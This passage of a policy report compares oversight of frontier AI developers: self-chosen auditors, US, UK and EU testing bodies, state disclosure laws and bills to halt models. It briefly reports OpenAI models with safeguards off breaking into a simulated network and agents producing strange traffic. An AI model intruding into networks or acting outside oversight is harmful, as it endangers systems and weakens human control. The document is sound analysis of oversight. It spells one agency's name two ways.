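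Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. The gap is real, although Desai runs an audit company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter auditor qualifications.

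The administration prefers that the industry police itself. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise, and that they can slow their own models if they find the situation so dire. The companies do have the expertise, but one that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, which is a large part of why Amodei asked for coordination.

#### How far the auditors resemble Boeing's unit

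The accord resembles the delegation of aircraft certification in that the company picks and pays the people who check its work. An outside auditor has no promotion to lose, unlike a member of Boeing's unit, but it can lose the contract and may want other work from the same client.

In other ways the comparison makes the accord look stronger than it is. Boeing could not deliver an aircraft without a certificate, but an AI company can release a model whatever its auditor thinks. Because the company does not need the auditor's approval, it may put less pressure on the auditor, but it can also ignore the auditor's work more easily.

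The FAA also wrote the safety standards that Boeing's unit applied, whereas each AI company will write its own minimum standards. After the crashes, the FAA could take back the authority to issue certificates and use its own inspectors. The White House has delegated no authority to the AI companies' auditors that it could take back, and the government's own team of testers is very small.

### Public testing bodies

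That team belongs to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay for about 20 people at $500,000 each, the lower cost in the earlier staffing estimate, compared with 181 people in that estimate's middle case.

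CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose products the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

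In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Supporters hope it will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

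The move changes little in law, because CAISI already answered to the president as part of the Commerce Department. In practice, it puts the testers closer to people who want American AI companies to win. CAISI no longer publishes its results, so outsiders can't watch for a change in tone.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget, or roughly $80 million a year. That is close to the $91 million in the staffing estimate, but the institute spends it on research and testing rather than on a permanent team for each company. It still publishes its findings, and on 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But the institute needs companies' agreement to test their models and has no power to stop a release, so it is more like a well-funded METR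 than the PRA.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of these bodies. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

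The AI Office's weak points are its reach and its staff. The Act's gap on companies' internal use of their models limits what the office can examine, and the biggest developers do most of their work in California. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that includes lawyers and economists, and many staff promote AI or work on other parts of the Act. An official in Brussels with the power to evaluate a model also learns much less than one who attends the meetings where a company decides how to train its next model.

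### State laws

American states have made some oversight compulsory, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers.

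New York's law also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, to assess large AI developers, as the governor's office announced in December 2025. No other American law comes as close to giving AI companies a supervisor that works alongside bank examiners. For now, the office relies mostly on what the companies report.

A reporting deadline helps only once a company knows it has something to report. A 72-hour deadline would probably have started running only in July, when OpenAI understood its agents' strange traffic. Officials would have heard sooner than from an annual report, but the deadline would not have helped anyone interpret the traffic in May.

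Illinois goes furthest. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company could cancel an audit under the accord when it became inconvenient, but not one required by this law. But the audits start late. A company that produces a new model every three months will have produced about four more before 2028, and each yearly audit would then have to cover four models.

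### Who could stop a model

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws because it was "not precise enough".

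The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove one of Gyges's main objections, since a company could no longer expel them at will. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that these proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

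The FRONTIER Act and the House "kill switch" bill are also before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed traits (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Congress has passed none of these proposals.

| Law or bill | Who could stop a model | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
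| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| House "kill switch" bill | The Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | The law itself would forbid it | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits |

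The standard in Anthropic's draft would be very hard to meet in time. Before anyone saw the hole at Davis-Besse, the NRC knew only of cracks at similar reactors and a small estimated chance of an accident, so a judge would probably not have called an accident imminent. Silicon Valley Bank's failure became imminent, in the ordinary sense, only in its last days. The PRA, by contrast, can restrict a bank based on a forecast.

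After *Slaughter*, requiring a court's approval would make it harder for the White House to block a model because it disliked the company. The draft also sets a demanding standard of proof, but court approval doesn't require one. A court could instead decide whether officials had reasonable grounds for concern.

### The five answers side by side

The state laws in this table are those of California, New York and Illinois.

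| Arrangement | Who grants access and can withdraw it | Who chooses and pays the overseer | What it may publish | Who can order a change | How many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic chooses, METR's donors pay | Its own reports, after Anthropic's redactions | Only Anthropic | 6 |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, for a set period and scope | OpenAI chooses, and METR takes no cash from it | Their own reports, after redactions and possible delays | Only OpenAI | 6 from Apollo for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks |
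| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | Each company chooses and pays | The dated commitments do not cover it | Only the company | No minimum |
| CAISSI | Companies, by agreement | The US government | It has stopped publishing | Only the company | A budget for about 20 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Companies, by agreement | The British government | Test results | Only the company | A budget of about $80 million |
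| EU AI Office | The law | The EU | Its decisions, without trade secrets | The European Commission | Over 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
| State laws | The law, mostly to written reports | Companies report on themselves, with independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | Companies publish their own safety frameworks | States can fine companies that break the disclosure rules | No fixed number |
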